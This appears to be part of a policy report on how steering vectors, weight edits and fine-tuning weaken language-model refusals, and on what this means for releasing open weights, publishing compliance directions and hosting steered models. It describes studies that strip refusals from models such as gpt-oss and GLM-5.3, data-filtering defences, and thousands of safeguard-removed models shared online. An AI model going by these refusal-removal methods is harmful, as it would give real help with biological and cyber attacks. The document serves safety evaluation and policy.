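In the simplest case, a weight edit adds the same vector as steering, at the same layer and strength for every token. The model then computes the same activations, so its refusals should weaken by the same amount. The results from Xiong and colleagues would therefore be a reasonable guide to the effect of a permanent compliance vector. They are a less certain guide for a permanent JSON vector, because Xiong and colleagues adjusted that vector's strength to each activation, and a fixed strength could do more or less harm.

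Fine-tuning a model to follow formatting instructions might be safer or more dangerous than steering or a permanent edit. Training can teach a model to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, which a fixed vector can't do, but the Alpaca results show that this doesn't happen automatically. Researchers could compare the three methods by using each to give the same model the same JSON ability, then sending each version the same harmful requests, both directly and inside jailbreaks. The three versions would need to produce valid JSON equally often, since otherwise a method could look safer only because it had changed the model less.

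## What release policies should assume

Compliance directions affect three decisions: whether to release a model's weights, whether to publish a direction for a model that is already public, and whether to host a steered model for customers. The same attack success rate can matter a great deal for one decision and hardly at all for another, because potential misusers have different alternatives in each case. Some of these decisions are also harder to reverse. A company can stop steering a hosted model at any time, but it can't take back weights or directions that other people have downloaded.

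### Testing the model an attacker would build

A developer who releases weights should assume that some users will run the model without its refusals, since weight edits and fine-tuning have at least partly removed them from every well-studied open-weight model. The released version's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of risk. A better measure is how much the model could help someone once it stops refusing.

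Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to measure how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in an attacker's hands before OpenAI released it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They then trained several versions of the model as that attacker might. Training one version to stop refusing cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up. Other versions also had extra training in biology, with access to a web browser, or in hacking puzzles.

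They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The extra training in hacking made little difference. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could already do in biology, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

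Testing only the released version of a model is not enough, because refusals can hide what it is able to do. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it scored above OpenAI's 20% baseline for human experts. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so removing its refusals could not reveal any hidden ability there.

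The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same harmful training. Their estimate of what gpt-oss could do may be too low, because they had limited training data and simple tools, and did not train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had left out of its original training. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

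OpenAI argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that release tests should cover a reasonable range of ways an attacker could modify the model. Casper and colleagues would include fine-tuning, steering, weight edits and pruning. Apart from gpt-oss, they knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, though their survey covers releases only up to 2025.

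OpenAI's conclusion was also temporary because it depended on gpt-oss being too weak to cross the threshold. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Open-weight models have since moved closer to the best hosted ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI also found that the gap in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026.

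The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release and describes its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

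Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, giving only selected security partners access in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

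According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai explained the caution in the model card, writing that the model's cyber skills had grown faster than expected. Its score on one test of exploiting software flaws was 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The weights came out on 28 August.

Staged access of this kind gives defenders a head start and lets the developer change its mind, but it does much less to keep the safeguards in place. Z.ai described three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the first two, and weight edits can undo the third. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its restrictions were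 removed. In separate tests, it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Epoch AI later found that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

A developer could not justify releasing a model with those abilities by arguing, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that even a version trained for harm would be too weak to matter. The developer would need to show that others can already do the same things with existing models, or keep the dangerous ability out of the model.

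### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't reduce its ability to answer them. A developer can also limit that ability by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model can give little harmful help even if someone disables its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test this. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. The other used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

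The effect was measured with WMDP-Bio, a public set of fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. On the version of the test that was hardest to game, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They had about as much general knowledge as a model trained on all the data.

It was also hard to teach the filtered models the biology they were missing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of that kind of text, over 10,000 training steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods. Those methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one of them, but it didn't restore the missing biology in the filtered models. This matters for well-meaning developers too, because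 they often fine-tune open-weight models for other purposes.

Even 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues ran each attack in less than a day on two processors. They think finding good training data may be harder for an attacker, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

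A more basic weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one. Adding a second defence, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could often find it without the model, so the model may add little help in such cases.

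Filtering also seems to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but not its willingness to help. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic or generally harmful text, which had not reliably made models harder to attack. They suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, which a filter can remove, but can learn to comply with harmful requests from almost anything. If so, a compliance direction should work about as well on a filtered model as on an unfiltered one, though the filtered model would give worse answers. This protection is useful in biology but harder to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

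It matters how thoroughly the developer filters training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A model can evidently learn a subject from half of the documents about it.

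Later studies have tried to filter training data more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed learning of the filtered subject as much as cutting computing power to less than 1/7,000 of the original amount, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

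In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also trained models against the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make some of the removed text less likely. Afterwards, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

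| Fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Suppression after training | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| Suppression during training | 3.1× | 4.1× | 13.5× | 20.4× |

The advantage of suppressing knowledge during training grew with model size, which is encouraging because dangerous models will be much larger than these. Performance on other subjects fell modestly, though somewhat more in biology.

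The absolute amounts are less encouraging. The largest model needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text, about 0.01% of its original training data. The table also puts the figure of 7,000 in perspective, since token filtering slowed the original learning enormously but only about doubled the effort needed to undo the filtering. Policymakers should therefore assess how hard a safeguard is to reverse separately from how well it works at release.

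Document filtering failed after only 100,000 tokens in this experiment but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which might improve quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions. The ability to answer questions is more relevant to safety, but neither study tested whether a model could help someone through a complete dangerous task.

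Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for open models of biological sequences, which don't converse and so can't refuse requests. Developers of several such models have left out viral genomes or proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work had not tested how well this protection lasts after further training.

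### What governments ask of open-weight developers

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, warns that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. The 2026 edition makes the same point and describes safeguards as easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones.

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should use safety measures that withstand both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they distribute the model. Refusal training alone would probably not meet that standard in an open-weight model. Data filtering might come closer, at least for biology.

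In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government and trusted partners up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), the order bars interpreting the framework as a licensing requirement. Officials presented the framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August.

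Several outlets then reported that the White House framework leaves out open-weight models (e.g. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*; Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Gao attributes the exclusion to two people with knowledge of the meeting, who described what government advisers had told the companies there. The reports agree, but they are accounts of one private meeting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Outsiders can't check them against the framework's text because the White House had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

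The exclusion may also be temporary. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

If the reports are right, the framework excludes open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, and gives the government an early look only at closed models, which are easier to withdraw. The government can still test open-weight models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then the results can only help people prepare. One argument for the exclusion is that the framework is voluntary and covers American developers, so including open-weight models could delay American releases without affecting Chinese ones that are about as capable. That would be a stronger argument against a long delay than against telling developers to test a version without refusals.

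### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. In July 2026, the largest platform for sharing AI models hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. The count doesn't show how many people use these models, how many are copies of the same few originals, or how well the changes worked. One uploader claimed that a modified model still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. But even if most of the 6,500 were duplicates or failures, the supply would still be large.

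The platform's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not automatically break this rule, because its creator may have had another purpose. In early October, the platform took down one model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others from the same uploader with more general descriptions. The platform did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently.

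A rule based on stated purpose is easy to evade by changing the description. It would be even less effective against compliance directions, because the creator of a JSON vector could honestly describe it as a formatting aid and never learn that it weakens refusal. Casper and colleagues add that platforms struggle to check models at this scale. They hope that methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights will help, but adding a vector while the model runs does not change its weights.

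People have legitimate reasons to want these models. Ho (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the resulting models to everyone. This distinction is a good one, because ready-made models mainly help people who lack the skill or determination to remove the safeguards themselves.

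### How much a published direction adds

For a model that is already public, release policies should consider the marginal risk of a new compliance direction. The direction usually adds almost no risk from deliberate attackers, because removing refusal directly is more effective than steering with a compliance vector, and thousands of modified models are available to people who can't do it themselves. If a model already accepts the dangerous tasks, as SaferAI found with GLM-5.2, a compliance direction has no refusal left to weaken on those tasks. An attacker with the weights could also compute a similar direction from public data, so withholding the vector would make research somewhat harder while doing almost nothing to stop attackers.

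Uren (2026) takes a related view of hacking tools in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had urged organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users, and agrees that they can't. On this view, effort spent restricting models would do more good if spent fixing software.

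That argument works best for skilled attackers. It doesn't cover a company that downloads a vector to improve formatting, adds it to a customer service model and never tests the model on harmful requests. The company would not have chosen a model without refusals. Most of its customers can't access the weights, so the vector can greatly increase the harmful help they can get from the service. A published compliance direction might therefore do more harm through legitimate users who trust it than through criminals, who are the usual concern.

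Relying on marginal risk is also a problem because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases could each add little risk and still push the open-weight frontier to a dangerous level. Suppose a policy accepts any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. Six releases in a row could each add 4 points and pass, raising the best score by 24 points in total. The narrow gap between open-weight and hosted models makes this a practical concern. If a hosted model crosses a danger threshold today, an open-weight model may well cross it within about half a year, perhaps without a large jump in any single release. Developers should therefore also limit absolute risk.

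This objection applies more to weights than to directions, because a direction adds no new knowledge to the model. But weakening refusal does more harm as models become more capable, so evidence that a direction is harmless in a weak model will not stay valid for the model's successors.

Publishing a direction would also add real risk if the model's developer had managed to make refusal hard to remove. Some defences against weight edits do this by making the refusal direction hard to estimate. Anyone who published a compliance direction that still worked would save later attackers the search. For such a model, a researcher has good reason to tell the developer first and to publish the finding without the vector. Current defences are too weak for this case to be common.

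Open weights also have benefits. Casper and colleagues list wider research and less concentrated power among them, and note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model. According to Gao, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and strengthen defensive cybersecurity, though all three have a commercial interest in the matter. Steering research depends on open weights even more directly, because it requires access to a model's activations. Without them, outside researchers could not have discovered that a JSON vector can weaken refusal, and companies that steer their models would know less about the danger.

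Publishing interpretability research has drawbacks too. Many of the modified models now in circulation build on the 2024 discovery of the refusal direction, which also made possible much of the work on defences, including the methods for cleaning steering vectors and for training models to connect harm with refusal. Arditi, who led that research, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about models without safeguards. According to Ho, Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions, so that users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

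A compliance direction that left refusal of harmful requests intact would be one such middle way, but nobody can yet count on a new direction having that property. Anyone who publishes one should therefore measure its effect on refusal and report the result alongside it. The most useful figures would be attack success rates with and without the vector, for direct requests and for jailbreaks, at each strength the publisher recommends. The publisher should also name the exact version of the model, because the same vector may do more harm on a fine-tuned version. If a cleaned version of the vector keeps most of the benefit, it makes sense to publish that one as the default. These steps would not stop an attacker, but they would help the companies most likely to cause harm by accident.

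### Hosting a steered model

A company that hosts a steered model has the most control over it and the clearest duty to test it, because customers can't see the steering vector. The company should assume that steering may weaken refusal even when the vector comes from harmless data, and that a model that refuses direct harmful requests may still comply when jailbroken.

In a large service, even moderate changes in the attack success rate matter. Suppose customers send 1,000 harmful requests a day. The unsteered Llama-3-8B, with an attack success rate of 2%, would answer 20 of them. Adding the compliance vector built by Xiong and colleagues raises the rate to 38.5%, so the model would answer 385. The company's ordinary traffic would look the same, except that false refusals might become rarer and customers happier.

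The company should send the same requests to the service with and without steering. In a small test, a model could give no harmful answers to 50 requests and still have a true harmful-answer rate of almost 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, a company would need roughly 600 requests for each version, although sending both versions the same requests should reduce that number. Someone should also read a sample of the replies to check the automatic judge.

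The company should run these tests on the model it serves, including any fine-tuning, and at the highest steering strength it allows. If customers can choose their own vectors, testing a few of them is weak evidence about the rest, as the experiments with arbitrary features showed. It would be safer to limit the strength and rely more on safeguards outside the model.

A company that hosts a model can screen requests and replies, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. It can also apply the vector only where it is needed, or switch it off for requests that a filter flags. These measures might make up for some loss of refusal, so the company should test the whole service with its filters on. It should also test the model with the filters off to learn how much the service depends on them.

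Some companies may not need the vector. On Llama-3-8B, for example, JSON steering raised attack success by more than it raised the share of valid JSON. Checking each reply with a short script and asking the model to try again if the check fails could give a similar benefit without changing the model's activations. A written instruction might still affect refusal, so the company would want to test that too.

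Outside pressure to do any of this is weak. The licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service, according to Phoenix's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Smaller companies can steer the model and sell access to it without a review. Revenue roughly indicates how many people a service reaches, but not whether a vector has weakened the model's refusals, and small companies are less likely to have staff who would think to check.
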